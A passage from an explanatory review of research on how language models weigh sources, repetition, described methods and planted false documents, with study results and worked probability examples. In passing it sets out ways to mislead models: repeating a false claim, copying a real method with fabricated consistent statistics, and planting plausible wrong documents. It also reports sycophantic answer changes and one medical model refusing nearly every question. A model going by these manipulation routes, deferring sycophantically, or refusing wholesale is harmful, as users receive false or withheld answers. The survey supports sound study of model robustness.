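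Government sources ranked highest, followed by newspapers, with private individuals and social media accounts together at the bottom. Eleven of the 13 models preferred both government sources and newspapers to both private individuals and social media accounts. Agreement between the models' rankings was 0.74, where 1 means identical rankings. All 13 preferred a table with any source to one marked as having none. Eleven models kept the same ranking when they were allowed to answer that the question couldn't be settled. Most gave that answer less than half the time, although nothing in the prompt could settle the disagreement.

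A model can rank sources consistently but prefer one only slightly over another. In Gemma-3-4B, for which Schuster and colleagues give exact figures, a government source had an advantage of 29.6 points over no source, but only 3.4 points over a social media account. Within each type of source, all the models favoured newspapers with larger circulations and accounts with more followers. A person's age, gender or academic title made little difference.

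No one can judge whether the ranking is right, because an invented registry has no record of accuracy. Schuster and colleagues also point out that the best source depends on the topic, as when the Yale students trusted Oppenheimer over *Pravda* on atomic submarines.

### Repetition outweighs the source

Schuster and colleagues then showed the social media account's table twice and the government's table once. This moved the models an average of 30.0 points towards the repeated version, and all 13 now preferred it to the government's. When the second copy came from a different account, the shift was 33.9 points. When both accounts' names appeared above a single table, the shift was only 6.2 points, and the models still preferred the government's version.

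Suppose that social media accounts are right 70% of the time and government registries 80%. If two accounts that checked independently contradict a registry, a model should believe the accounts, because their combined likelihood ratio is (70/30)², or 5.4, while the registry's is 4. If one account posts the same claim twice, the ratio is still only 2.3, so the model should believe the registry. A model that counted independent sources in this way would respond to a second account however the tables were arranged, and would ignore a second copy from the same account.

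These models did nearly the opposite, responding strongly to a second copy of the text, whoever had posted it, and only weakly to a second name. Someone could therefore overcome the models' preference for official sources by posting the same false claim twice. Schuster and colleagues greatly reduced the effect in one small model by fine-tuning it (training it further on examples). They measured answers given without written reasoning, so current reasoning models may behave differently.

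### Near-zero discernment between real news sites

Ashkinaze and colleagues used 132 real news sites, split evenly across every combination of three popularity levels and two reliability levels. They took the reliability scores from an index that combines several published ratings of news sites. They ran about 670,000 trials on 13 models, from GPT-3.5-Turbo to GPT-5.

Suppose a trial asks for Angola's teacher-to-pupil ratio (the numbers here are invented). The true figure is 30, and the model answers 36. The experimenters produce a claim by multiplying the true figure by ⅓, ½, 1, 2 or 3. Here they double it to 60. They tell the model that a named site said the answer is 60, then ask it again. The model now answers 45, so its update is 9.

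Let P₁ and P₂ be the model's first and second answers, C the claim, T the truth and R the site's reliability. The improvement on offer, I, is how much closer to the truth the model would get by adopting the claim:

$$I = |P_1 - T| - |C - T|$$

Here I is 6 − 30 = −24, so adopting the claim would make the answer worse by 24. If the site had given the true figure, I would be +6. In symbols, with ρ for rank correlation, the two measures of discernment are:

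$$\text{source discernment} = \rho(|P_1 - P_2|,\ R) \qquad \text{truth discernment} = \rho(|P_1 - P_2|,\ I)$$

Overall, the size of the update correlated only at about 0.03 with the site's reliability and 0.07 with its popularity. The table gives results for seven of the models. Correct defence is how often models kept a correct answer.

| Model | Source discernment | Truth discernment | Correct defence (%) |
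|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.06 | 0.08 | 87 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 83 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.04 | 0.09 | 78 |
| GPT-5 | 0.03 | 0.22 | 92 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.03 | 0.16 | 56 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.03 | −0.25 | 53 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.02 | −0.01 | 54 |

Newer and larger models were usually better at telling true claims from false ones and at defending correct answers, but not at telling good sources from bad. GPT-5 was the best of all 13 models at telling true claims from false ones, but its score for telling good sources from bad was only about half of GPT-4o's. Across all trials, models that started with a wrong answer moved away from the truth (22.1% of trials) slightly more often than towards it (21.3%).

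The correlations somewhat understate discernment because the updates are in raw units. A question whose answer is in the millions produces larger updates than one whose answer is four, whatever the source. Even a model that always updated more for better sources would therefore have a correlation well below 1.

Ashkinaze and colleagues avoided this problem in another comparison, which matched trials with the same question and multiplier but different sites. For every model, the more reliable site produced the larger update in 51% or 52% of matched pairs, with ties counted as half. If models either adopt a claim completely or ignore it, this means they adopted claims from the more reliable site only 2 to 4 percentage points more often. Some of the matched sites differed only slightly in reliability, so the gap between very good and very bad sites may be larger.

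### Bad judgement or unused judgement?

A model can fail this test either because it lacks information about which sites are reliable or because it has that information and doesn't use it. To separate these causes, Ashkinaze and colleagues analysed a version of the prompt in which models had to rate the site's reliability from 0 to 1 before answering and were told to update more for reliable sites.

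The models' ratings of the sites had a correlation of 0.41 with the published ones, so their judgement was mediocre but far from useless. Under this prompt, source discernment was 0.089 when measured against the published ratings and 0.46 when measured against the models' own. If the models had ignored their own ratings, the second figure would also have been close to zero. If they had applied them fully, it should have been higher, although the problem with raw units makes it hard to know how much higher. The models therefore appear both to rate sites imperfectly and to apply their own ratings only partly.

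The 0.46 figure may also make the models look better than they are. They rated each site after reading its claim, so a model could have given a site a low rating because it found the claim absurd, and the rating would then partly reflect a decision the model had already made. A rough calculation is consistent with this. If reliability affected updates only through the ratings, source discernment against the published scores should be about 0.41 × 0.46, or 0.19, which is twice the observed value. Ratings that varied from trial to trial could also explain the difference.

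Schuster and colleagues found a similar gap between models' stated preferences and their behaviour. They asked their 13 models directly which of two sources was more credible, for 15 kinds of contrast between sources. In 139 of the 195 combinations of model and contrast, the stated preference had the same direction as the model's behaviour but was significantly stronger. In 38, the model's stated preference was the opposite of the one it showed in its behaviour.

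### Is the site's claim only hearsay?

In the experiment by Ashkinaze and colleagues, the models received only a user's statement that a news site gave a certain figure, not the site itself. Because the user might be mistaken or lying, the models may have treated every claim as an unverified rumour and so had little reason to distinguish between sites.

This would justify smaller updates, but not equal updates for good and bad sites. If the user is at all likely to be quoting the site correctly, a claim from a good site is still better evidence than one from a bad site. In Jhang's experiment, sentences introduced with "someone said that" still moved the models' estimates, usually by somewhat less, which would still allow the size of the update to depend on the source.

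Ashkinaze and colleagues tested the objection on GPT-4.1-Mini and GPT-5-Mini. In one new prompt, they told the model that it had searched the web and verified that the site gave this answer. In another, they presented the claim as a search result. For GPT-4.1-Mini, source discernment was 0.029 with the original wording, 0.037 with the verified claim and 0.034 with the search result. For GPT-5-Mini, the figures were 0.023, 0.014 and 0.002. None of the changes was statistically significant. With 2,000 trials per condition, the test could have missed an increase of a few hundredths, but not one large enough to make the models' source discernment strong. The test covered only two small models, and both new prompts still contained a one-line claim rather than a real page.

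### Experts, friends and other models

Models respond more clearly when the label describes what kind of person is giving the answer. In *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, Bajaj and Tiganj (2026) asked Grok-3 Mini, Llama 3.3 70B, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek V3.1 yes-or-no questions. They told the models that one, three, five or nine friends, experts or other language models had given the same answer.

The models agreed with nine mistaken experts on 36.5% of reading comprehension questions, and with nine mistaken language models on 16.0%. They answered 10% to 12% of these questions wrong without any advice, so the other language models had little influence. The gap was similar on questions that required several steps of reasoning (39.0% against 15.5%) and on moral judgements (63.9% against 38.7%). Nine friends had about as much influence as nine language models.

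Bajaj and Tiganj also measured token probabilities in Llama 3.3 70B on the reading questions. Nine mistaken experts multiplied the odds of the wrong answer by about 2,900 on average, compared with 40 for nine language models and 10 for nine friends. Nine independent witnesses would justify the same updates if each were right 71%, 60% and 56% of the time, respectively.

Those accuracies are not absurd. The experimenters chose the groups' answers at random, so the experts were right only half the time, but the models had no way to know this. The results therefore show that the models give weight to the word "expert", but not that they give it too much. The reading questions are the most worrying case, because there the models sometimes abandoned an answer they could have checked in the passage.

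When an expert and another language model disagreed, the models changed their original answer in only 7% to 13% of cases, depending on the type of question. When they did change it, they moved towards the expert 81% to 95% of the time. When a friend replaced the expert, only 28% to 40% of the changes were towards the friend, and most were towards the other language model.

In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) found similar effects in GPT-5.6 Terra, GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5. They took exam questions that a model had answered correctly and added a claim supporting a plausible wrong answer. The models adopted the wrong answer more often when the claim came from an expert, a reference work or a lookup tool than when it came from the user. A neutral third party had less influence than the user. When the user and a credible source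 supported different wrong answers, a model that changed its answer usually followed the source.

The size of the difference varied between models. In a further test, half the suggestions were true corrections of a model's mistakes. Claude Sonnet 5 adopted 78% of suggestions from the user and 98% of those from credible sources, while Claude Opus 5 adopted 21% and 27%. The choice of model made far more difference than the source of the suggestion. Claude Opus 5's low rates look more like blanket scepticism than good judgement of sources, because even if every credible suggestion it accepted was a true correction, it still rejected nearly half of the true corrections from those sources.

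A model might simply repeat whatever answer it has just read, so these comparisons don't show how much of the shift in answers depends on having a source. *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* (2026) includes a control in which the prompt states "The answer is X" without attributing it to anyone, and compares this with attributing the answer to named people or a panel of experts. The unattributed statement accounts for most of the shift.

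### One bad source, with and without a good one

In *The SMeL Test* (short for Synthetic Media Literacy), Ahdritz and Kleiman (2025) explicitly told models to ignore untrustworthy sources. They had GPT-4o write pages about fictional government agencies, crimes and disasters in the style of various websites, from *Encyclopaedia Britannica* to fan fiction and the anonymous message board 4chan. Each page had a matching web address.

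In the first task, a model had to answer a factual question when the only page containing an answer was untrustworthy. The correct response was to say it didn't know. In the second, a trustworthy page and an untrustworthy one gave different figures. In the third, the model was given two such pages and had to write a factual summary without using the untrustworthy one. The table shows how often models failed when the untrustworthy page was in the style of 4chan and the trustworthy one in the style of *Britannica*.

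| Model | 4chan page alone (%) | Conflict with *Britannica* (%) | Summary of both (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 90.5 | 18.3 | 45.7 |
| GPT-4o | 99.5 | 10.3 | 19.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.3 | 2.7 | 6.7 |
| o4-mini | 95.8 | 1.3 | 23.7 |
| o3 | 99.2 | 1.3 | 40.7 |

OpenAI's o3 almost always chose *Britannica* over 4chan, but it repeated 4chan's figure in 99% of cases when it had no better source. The instructions told the model to abstain rather than guess, so o3 failed to follow them even if it ranked the sources correctly. Without those instructions, a figure from 4chan may be a reasonable best guess about an agency's budget if no other page mentions it.

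Ahdritz and Kleiman also read some of the models' written reasoning. In some of it, Gemini 2.5 Pro judged a source correctly but did not apply that judgement. In one case, it noted that a fan fiction page was creative writing and should be used with caution, then included a grant programme from the story in its factual summary. With real news articles, it sometimes recognised that Reuters was more trustworthy than an unknown site but still declined to choose between them.

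The pages imitated each site's style, so the test doesn't show how much the web addresses contributed. A model could have rejected the 4chan page because it was badly written. The models date from 2025 or earlier. Those with a reasoning step did much better than the others when two pages conflicted.

### Do the two largest studies disagree?

Schuster and colleagues found that models consistently prefer better sources, but Ashkinaze and colleagues found almost no preference. Both studies tested Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-14B, so the choice of models can't fully explain the difference.

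Schuster and colleagues had models choose between two documents, which invites a comparison, while Ashkinaze and colleagues measured how much models shifted after a single claim. The SMeL Test supports the idea that this difference matters, since o3 rarely responded correctly to a bad source unless a good one was also available. But Bajaj and Tiganj found large effects with a single group of advisers, and Shapira and colleagues found effects with a single claim. Chiang and Lee offered a choice between two pages and found almost no effect, so the number of documents cannot be the whole explanation either.

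The range of sources probably matters more. A model can distinguish a civil registry from a social media account, or an expert from a friend, by their names alone. Ashkinaze and colleagues used 132 sites, all of which were news sites. To rank them, a model needs information about each site's record, because an unreliable site can have as respectable a name as a good newspaper. Both studies found that models favour popular sources, which suggests that models use fame as a substitute for that information.

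The two results may also be closer in size than they sound. Schuster and colleagues measured probabilities, which can reveal a preference too small to change many answers, such as Gemma-3-4B's 3.4-point advantage for government over social media. Chiang and Lee recorded only answers, which may be why they found so little preference. The two studies don't contradict each other, because a model can rank kinds of sources in a sensible order and still give the better source hardly any extra weight. Running the two-table test on the 132 real sites would show how much of the remaining difference comes from the task and how much from the sources.

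### Conflicting pages about real claims

In all these experiments, the researchers decided which source gave which answer. For *Resolving Conflicting Evidence in Automated Fact-Checking* (2025), Ge, Wu and colleagues built CONFACT, a dataset of 611 real claims for which a Google search returned pages on both sides. One claim was that the footballer Paul Pogba had quit the French national team over remarks by President Macron. Mehr News Agency reported that he had, while the BBC reported that Pogba called the story fake and planned to sue.

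Of the 611 claims, 486 were false, so always answering "no" would be right 79.5% of the time. Llama-3.1, Qwen-2 and Mistral, answering directly from the retrieved passages, were right 71.4%, 78.4% and 77.6% of the time. Taking a vote across the passages raised accuracy to almost 80% for all three, but mainly because the result was nearly always "no", which was wrong for most of the true claims. GPT-4o had no clear advantage over these smaller models.

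Ge and colleagues then gave each passage a note on its publisher's record, taken from a site that rates news media. The notes raised the accuracy of direct answers by 0.8 to 2.3 points. They should have helped much more if the models had failed only because they didn't know the publishers. Some publishers had no rating, which limited the possible gain, but the small improvement again suggests that models make poor use of what they know about a source.

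People found the task difficult too. Four language-technology researchers judged a sample of 20 claims and often answered that they were unsure. They were right 49% of the time without the notes and 50% with them. The people who had labelled the dataset were also poor judges of publishers. They had rated a misleading source trustworthy in about 70% of the cases where the rating site considered it unreliable.

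## Do models check the substance of evidence or its presentation?

Readers who know nothing about a publisher can still check whether the author's method could answer the question and whether the figures agree with one another. They can also judge the text by its presentation, such as a confident tone, technical vocabulary or a list of references. Presentation is a useful clue because careful people tend to write carefully, but anyone can imitate it without doing the research.

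In early experiments, signs of scholarship made little difference to models. Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024), in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, collected web pages on both sides of disputed questions, such as whether aspartame causes cancer. They gave models one paragraph arguing yes and one arguing no, and counted how often the answer agreed with each paragraph. Adding scientific references to a paragraph, or rewriting it in a more objective tone, did not make it more persuasive and sometimes made it less so. Adding a line stating which question the text was about made it considerably more persuasive, though the line contained no evidence. The models also rated how convincing each paragraph was from 1 to 5, but these ratings were only weakly related to which paragraphs their answers agreed with.

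Wan and colleagues tested GPT-4, Claude Instant and three open models of the time. Later models respond strongly to at least one sign of rigour, a description of how somebody reached a number.

### One analyst against three other sources

Pradhan and Goley had six models settle a disagreement in a workplace chat. In the venture capital version, an investment team wants to know what percentage of a company's customers stay with it. A senior partner, a bank, a customer and an analyst on the team all give figures, and the partner asks the AI assistant for its best estimate. The other two versions are about the return on an advertising campaign and the prevalence of a disease in a county.

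The analyst's message came in six forms:

- the figure alone
- the figure with a suitable method
- the same method with plausible statistics
- the same method with impossible statistics
- an unsuitable method described in technical jargon
- the unsuitable method with statistics

The main results come from trials in which the analyst disagreed with all three other sources. Pradhan and Goley measured the analyst's influence with the *Source Preference Index* (SPI):

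$$\text{SPI} = \frac{\hat{y} - c}{a - c}$$

Here ŷ is the model's estimate, a is the analyst's figure and c is the average of the other three. The index is 0 if the model's estimate equals that average and 1 if it equals the analyst's figure. In one trial, the analyst said 49% and the others said 85%, 82% and 80%, which average 82.3%. Claude Sonnet 4.5's estimate was about 52% to 55%. At 55%, the index is (55 − 82.3)/(49 − 82.3), or 0.82.

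### What makes the statistics impossible?

The analyst's plausible message in the venture capital version reports 75% retention among 2,400 customer accounts, with a 95% confidence interval of 72% to 78%. The impossible message gives the interval as 74.97% to 75.03%, which is only 0.06 percentage points wide. A confidence interval shows how much a result could be off because the analyst has only a sample. For a simple percentage, it extends in each direction by about

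$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.75 \times 0.25}{2400}} = 0.017$$

or 1.7 percentage points. The interval should therefore run from about 73.3% to 76.7%, which makes it almost 60 times as wide as the one reported. To get an interval as narrow as the analyst's, you would need about 8 million accounts. Among 2,400 accounts, a margin of 0.03 points is less than one account.

The other two flaws are harder to spot and less certain. The marketing analyst compares 14 regions and reports a p-value of 0.00003 (the probability of a result at least this extreme if the campaign had no effect). There are 3,432 ways to divide 14 regions into two groups of seven, so a test that compares the actual division with all the others cannot give a p-value below 1/3,432, or about 0.0003. But the analyst doesn't say that the groups were equal or that this was the test used.

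The public health analyst reports a correlation of 0.97 for a model that combines wastewater samples with clinical records. Noise in both measurements limits how closely they can agree, and Pradhan and Goley put the limit at about 0.75. But they also cite published correlations of up to about 0.87, so 0.97 is implausible rather than impossible.

### How much influence do impossible statistics have?

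The average index across the six models was about 0.56 when the analyst gave a suitable method and plausible statistics, 0.51 when the statistics were impossible, and only about 0.1 when the analyst gave the figure alone. Unsuitable methods gave the analyst little more influence than the figure alone, so jargon alone was not enough to sway the models.

Most of the analyst's influence came from describing a suitable method. Adding plausible statistics increased that influence further, and adding impossible statistics increased it about 74% as much. Pradhan and Goley argue that impossible statistics should not have increased it at all.

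The 74% is an average over fields that differ greatly. Pradhan and Goley also calculated how much of the four sources' total influence on the estimate came from the analyst. If all four had equal influence, the analyst's share would be 25%. The table shows this share, in percent, when the analyst described a suitable method with no statistics, plausible statistics or impossible ones. Unlike the index above, the share includes trials in which other sources agreed with the analyst.

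| Model | Venture capital: none | Plausible | Impossible | Public health: none | Plausible | Impossible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 60 | 72 | 60 | 74 | 75 | 84 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44 | 66 | 44 | 76 | 84 | 88 |
| GPT-5.4 | 45 | 62 | 46 | 61 | 69 | 76 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 35 | 48 | 43 | 51 | 62 | 68 |
| Qwen3 32B | 33 | 44 | 40 | 55 | 63 | 65 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B Think | 35 | 65 | 51 | 74 | 90 | 95 |

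In venture capital, where the flaw is clearest, impossible statistics gave the analyst almost no extra influence over Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 or GPT-5.4. In public health, an implausible correlation of 0.97 gave the analyst more influence over every model than a plausible 0.71 did. A reader who doesn't know the limit on this correlation would make the same mistake, because a higher correlation normally means a better forecast.

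The Claude models also discounted impossible statistics to some extent when Pradhan and Goley asked for the most credible source instead of an estimate. In venture capital, Claude Opus 4.5 chose the analyst 94% of the time with no statistics, 98% with plausible ones and 52% with impossible ones. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 81%, 98% and 72%. OLMo chose the analyst at least 97% of the time in all three cases.

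### Finding a flaw and relying on the source anyway

Pradhan and Goley also showed each model the analyst's message alone and asked the model to review it for statistical issues. All six models identified the impossible interval in at least 95% of their reviews. Five identified the implausible correlation in 75% to 97%, but GPT-5.4 did so in 20%. No model identified the marketing flaw in more than 23%. These figures count only reviews that named the specific flaw, because under this prompt the models criticised every valid claim too.

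In the group chat, the models rarely raised these problems. Pradhan and Goley could read the written reasoning of five models. This reasoning included doubts about the impossible interval in 12% to 29% of the venture capital trials, and about the statistics in the other two fields in about 1% to 6%. Even after doubting the interval, the models endorsed the analyst in 48% to 77% of cases, depending on the model. Endorsement after a doubt was usually more common in the other two fields, although OLMo endorsed the public health analyst in only 32% of the few cases where it had expressed doubt.

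In one trial, Claude Opus 4.5 called the interval "extraordinarily narrow" and then adopted the analyst's 75% as the most rigorous figure. In a public health trial, it said the high correlation might be a sign of overfitting (matching past data so closely that a forecast fails on new data), but then cited the same correlation as a reason to trust the analyst.

The percentages for written reasoning are approximate because a language model classified the reasoning. In 81 of 100 sampled cases, it agreed with a human about whether the reasoning questioned a source. Switching reasoning off in four of the models made little difference to the main result, as they still gave valid and impossible statistics almost the same weight.

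The experiment doesn't show that having several sources causes the failure, because the task also changed. The models looked for errors when they saw the message alone, but produced an estimate when they saw the chat. They might also have overlooked the interval if asked for an estimate from the analyst's message alone. Pradhan and Goley's warning prompts, which also reduced trust in valid figures, don't fully separate the two explanations.

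In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, GPT-5.4 failed to use what it knew about the track records. Models also fail to use what they know in other settings. *When Helpfulness Backfires* (2025) reports that models went along with illogical medical requests even when they knew enough to recognise the error.

### What the models register internally

Pradhan and Goley then examined the internal computations of Qwen3 32B and OLMo 3.1 32B Think. As a model reads, each of its layers computes a long list of numbers for every token. A *probe* is a simple classifier that tests whether these numbers contain a particular piece of information. Pradhan and Goley built a probe for methods by averaging the numbers separately for prompts with suitable methods and prompts with unsuitable ones. The difference between the two averages is a direction, and the probe classifies a new prompt by where it falls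 along it.

They trained each probe on one field and tested it on another, so that it could not succeed by recognising field-specific words such as "wastewater". The score is the probability that the probe ranks a random example of one kind above a random example of the other. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1.

| Difference the probe looks for | Qwen3 32B | OLMo 3.1 32B Think |
|---|---|---|
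| Suitable or unsuitable method | 0.83 | 0.92 |
| Statistics present or absent | 0.63 | 0.85 |
| Statistics valid or impossible | 0.52 | 0.56 |

The models therefore have a general internal signal for the kind of method a text describes and another for whether it includes statistics, but almost none for whether those statistics are possible. Neither message length nor jargon density explains the result for methods.

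Pradhan and Goley suggest that this comes from the training text. In every field, writers who use the right methodological terms tend to be better sources, so a model can learn one signal that works across fields. Published statistics are almost always consistent with one another, so a model has few inconsistent examples to learn from. They did not test this explanation directly, but OLMo 3 had the same weakness at every stage of its later training that they examined.

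For claims shown alone, the probes for valid statistics scored 0.87 in Qwen and 0.88 in OLMo. Pradhan and Goley conclude that combining several sources suppresses the signal. This may be because the probes use the model's activations at the end of the prompt, just before it replies. When the model is about to give an estimate, those activations may no longer encode whether one interval was too narrow.

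The scores for claims shown alone are inflated because the scoring method gives full credit to a probe that gets every answer backwards. Probes did this when transferred between public health and the other fields. Without that credit, the average scores would be 0.40 and 0.46, so the models had no general signal for impossible statistics even before the other sources were added.

The information may still be present when a score is near 0.5. In OLMo, a probe trained and tested only on venture capital still separated valid from impossible statistics in the group chat with a score of 0.995. The probe may have relied on superficial differences, since the impossible venture capital messages also include an extra p-value.

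A probe can find information that a model never uses, so Pradhan and Goley tested what affected the estimate by scrambling the model's internal numbers for the analyst's description and then restoring them one layer at a time. The description strongly affected the estimate when the analyst stood alone, and the results were almost the same for valid and impossible statistics. They also found no part of Qwen's network that reduced the analyst's influence when the statistics were impossible. Both analyses skipped the written reasoning, so they don't show what happens when a model reasons at length.

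### Hospital notes and Reddit posts

A study published in *The Lancet Digital Health* in February 2026 found a much larger difference between formats. Omar and colleagues gave 20 models false medical claims in hospital discharge notes, Reddit posts and short invented cases, and asked them to identify anything incorrect. The models accepted 46.1% of the false claims in hospital notes but only 8.9% of those from Reddit, according to Dennstädt's *Medical False Statements*. Reuters reported an overall rate of about 32% in *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* (2026).

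Eyal Klang, who co-led the study, concluded in Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?* that how a claim is written affects these models more than whether it is correct. Comparing the discharge notes with the Reddit posts can't establish that, because they contained different claims. *Accessing LLM Vulnerability to Medical Misinformation* reports that two physicians inserted one false recommendation into each real discharge note, such as advice to drink cold milk for bleeding from an inflamed oesophagus. The Reddit claims were rumours already in circulation, including one about rectal garlic, and the models' training text may have included debunkings of them.

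A false sentence is also harder to find in a long and otherwise accurate note. Physicians wrote the invented cases too, and models accepted relatively few of the false claims in them, which suggests that medical language isn't the whole explanation. A better test would put the same false claim in a discharge note and in a Reddit post of equal length.

Omar and colleagues did keep the claims the same when they varied the argument for them. Adding that many people supported a claim reduced acceptance by almost 20 percentage points on average. Adding that an experienced senior clinician had confirmed the claim increased acceptance overall, though not for claims from Reddit. These results are better evidence that presentation matters, but a clinician's endorsement is also a legitimate reason to think a medical claim is more likely to be true.

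GPT-4o accepted 10.6% of the false claims, while some models, including Gemma-3-4b-it, accepted more than 60%. MediPhi, a medical model, accepted none, but only because it refused to answer almost every question.

### Real results in a fixed format

Newer models respond to the content of evidence when its presentation stays the same. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (Igoe, Grand and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on biology hypotheses, such as whether a drug reduces a gene's activity in a particular cancer cell line. The models saw up to 16 real results from related experiments, one at a time, and after each gave a new probability that the hypothesis was true. On average, they raised the probability after supporting results, lowered it after opposing ones and changed it little after inconclusive ones.

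The models were less good at judging how much each result should count. Igoe and colleagues found that models changed their probabilities by more than the outcomes justified, and that the order of the results affected their conclusions. In the drug experiments, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol gave too little weight to results from other drugs that work in the same way, and too much to broad summaries across the whole genome. Given a true and a false hypothesis, they assigned the true one a higher probability about three-quarters of the time, but their probabilities were no more accurate overall than answering 50% every time. Because all the results were real, the experiment doesn't show whether these models would reject an impossible result.

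### When is it reasonable to trust a described method?

A reader who cannot repeat an analysis has good reason to trust someone who explains how she did it, because most people who describe a suitable method and a large sample have probably done the analysis. In Pradhan and Goley's chats, the analyst was also the only source to explain a method in any detail, while the marketing executive's figure came from a "gut" feeling. Pradhan and Goley agree that it is reasonable to give more weight to a source with a valid method, so a high index is not a mistake in itself.

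This defence applies fairly well to the public health and marketing cases, because few readers know the limits on those statistics. It doesn't apply to the impossible interval, because a model can check that with one line of arithmetic and nearly always does when asked to review the message.

An impossible interval should reduce trust in the analyst, especially if honest analysts rarely make such mistakes. Suppose 5% of analysts who describe this method invent their results, and 10% of these dishonest analysts report an impossible interval. If 1% of honest analysts also report one because of a typing or software error, the probability that this analyst invented the result rises from 5% to 34%. If only 0.1% of honest analysts do, it rises to 84%.

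In either case, the analyst deserves less trust than if she had reported no statistics at all. Yet in all six models' venture capital estimates, her share of influence was at least as large with impossible statistics as with none. Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came closer when choosing the most credible source, picking the analyst less often when her statistics were impossible than when she gave none.

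The defence also assumes that people who describe a method have usually followed it. Someone who wants to mislead a model can copy a description from a real study, attach any figure to it, and make the statistics consistent, so checking the arithmetic would not expose the deception. As more people did this, descriptions of methods would become weaker evidence.

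## Does a model's own knowledge protect it from a false document?

Even if a model cannot identify from a page's wording whether anyone did the research, it can still compare the page's claim with what it learned in training. How much this protects the model depends on when it relies on its training over the page.

### Documents with altered answers

Wu, Wu and Zou (2024), in *ClashEval*, asked six models more than 1,200 questions about drug doses, news, dates, Olympic records, names and places. They asked each question first without a document, then with a document that contained either the correct answer or an altered one. To alter the answers, they multiplied doses, records and news figures by factors from 0.1 to 10, and moved dates by up to 100 years. Altered names ranged from slightly wrong (Rob Greene for Bob Green) to absurd (Blob Lawnface).

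The table covers cases where the model's own answer was right and the document was false, and cases where the model was wrong and the document was right. The Claude models are the early 2024 versions.

| Model | Followed a false document despite knowing the answer (%) | Followed a correct document after a wrong answer (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 31 | 90 |
| Claude Sonnet | 40 | 88 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 49 | 86 |
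| Llama-3-8B | 53 | 79 |
| GPT-4o | 61 | 90 |
| GPT-3.5 | 63 | 84 |

This experiment's best-known finding, that models abandon correct knowledge more than 60% of the time, held only for GPT-4o and GPT-3.5. Claude Opus followed about half as many false documents as GPT-4o but accepted just as many corrections, so its resistance was not just a tendency to keep its own answer.

Models followed a document less often when its figure was further from their own answer, a tendency similar to the truth discernment that Ashkinaze and colleagues measured in GPT-5. They also followed a document less often when they had given their own answer a high token probability. For every 10-point rise in that probability, the share of documents they followed fell by 1 to 4.5 points, depending on the field. Even at the steepest rate, the share would fall by only 45 points as the probability rose from 0 to 100%,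 so a model could give its answer a probability near 100% and still follow a document that contradicted it.

The models could have made better use of their confidence. Wu and colleagues compared a model's answers with and without the document, ranked its confidence in each against its usual confidence in that condition, and kept the answer that ranked higher. This raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 62% to 75% and reduced the cases in which it wrongly followed a document by about two-thirds. However, it wrongly kept its own answer four times as often as before, though this was still the less common error.

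Adding four more documents on similar topics also helped GPT-4o. It followed 38% of false documents, down from 58%, and accepted 87% of corrections, down from 90%. Claude Opus lost more than it gained. It followed 24% of false documents, down from 29%, but accepted only 78% of corrections, down from 90%.

### A dose that is slightly wrong and one that is grossly wrong

One of the questions asks for the maximum daily dose of extended-release oxybutynin, a drug for an overactive bladder. The usual maximum is 30 mg. A document altered to state 1.2 times that dose gives 36 mg, and one altered to state 10 times that dose gives 300 mg.

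Suppose a model gives 30 mg a probability of 80%, 36 mg a probability of 5% and 300 mg a probability of 0.01%. Suppose also that reference pages are right 95% of the time, and that a page with an error is equally likely to show any of 20 wrong figures, including these. After reading a page that gives 36 mg or 300 mg, the model should have these odds for the page's figure against its own:

$$\text{36 mg: } \frac{0.05 \times 0.95}{0.80 \times 0.05 \times 0.05} \approx 24 \qquad \text{300 mg: } \frac{0.0001 \times 0.95}{0.80 \times 0.05 \times 0.05} \approx 0.05$$

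The model should therefore adopt 36 mg, at odds of 24 to 1 in favor, and reject 300 mg, at odds of about 21 to 1 against. Adopting 36 mg is reasonable when the source is usually right, even though it replaces a correct answer with a wrong one. Knowledge protects least against plausible errors, which someone planting a false document could exploit.

ClashEval counts that response as a failure, and altered documents are far more common in it than in ordinary use. *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) used 10,942 ClashEval records, 89% of which had an altered document. On these records, a method that ignored the document and declined to answer 62% of questions beat the system the paper proposes, but on the records with unaltered documents it scored 53.9 points lower than that system. Wu and colleagues warn that their figures are not error rates for everyday use.

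The high share of altered documents doesn't fully explain how often GPT-4o followed them, because Claude Opus received the same documents and followed them 30% less often for alterations of the same size.

### What newer models do

In *FutureBench*, Lai and Huang (2026) gave more recent models short news-style passages, some of which supported a plausible false answer. The prompt warned that the passage might be incorrect and told the model to give the answer it believed. On questions about events before their training cutoffs, o4-mini followed 34% of false passages and GPT-5.1 followed 43%, while DeepSeek-V3, Llama 4 Maverick and GPT-4.1 Mini followed 80% to 82%. On questions about events after the cutoff, which the models could rarely answer unaided, all five followed between 80% and 94%.

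The later events may have been harder, so a comparison within the earlier set is more informative. When DeepSeek-V3 had failed to answer a question correctly without a passage, it followed a false passage 92% of the time. Its overall rate of 80% implies a rate of about 63% on questions it had answered correctly. For Llama 4 Maverick, the rates were 93% and about 70%. Knowing the answer therefore prevented only about a quarter to a third of the errors in these two models.

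Carefully written falsehoods also mislead models from 2026. In *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Qwen3.6-27B and DeepSeek V4 Pro. The researchers chose 86 advanced questions in health, psychology and economics that every model answered correctly at least 80% of the time. A language model then expanded the most plausible wrong answer to each question into an encyclopaedia-style article.

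The models usually chose the article's answer. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 kept their own answers most often. All five did better on an older set of documents with obviously absurd claims, which fits the effect of plausibility in ClashEval.

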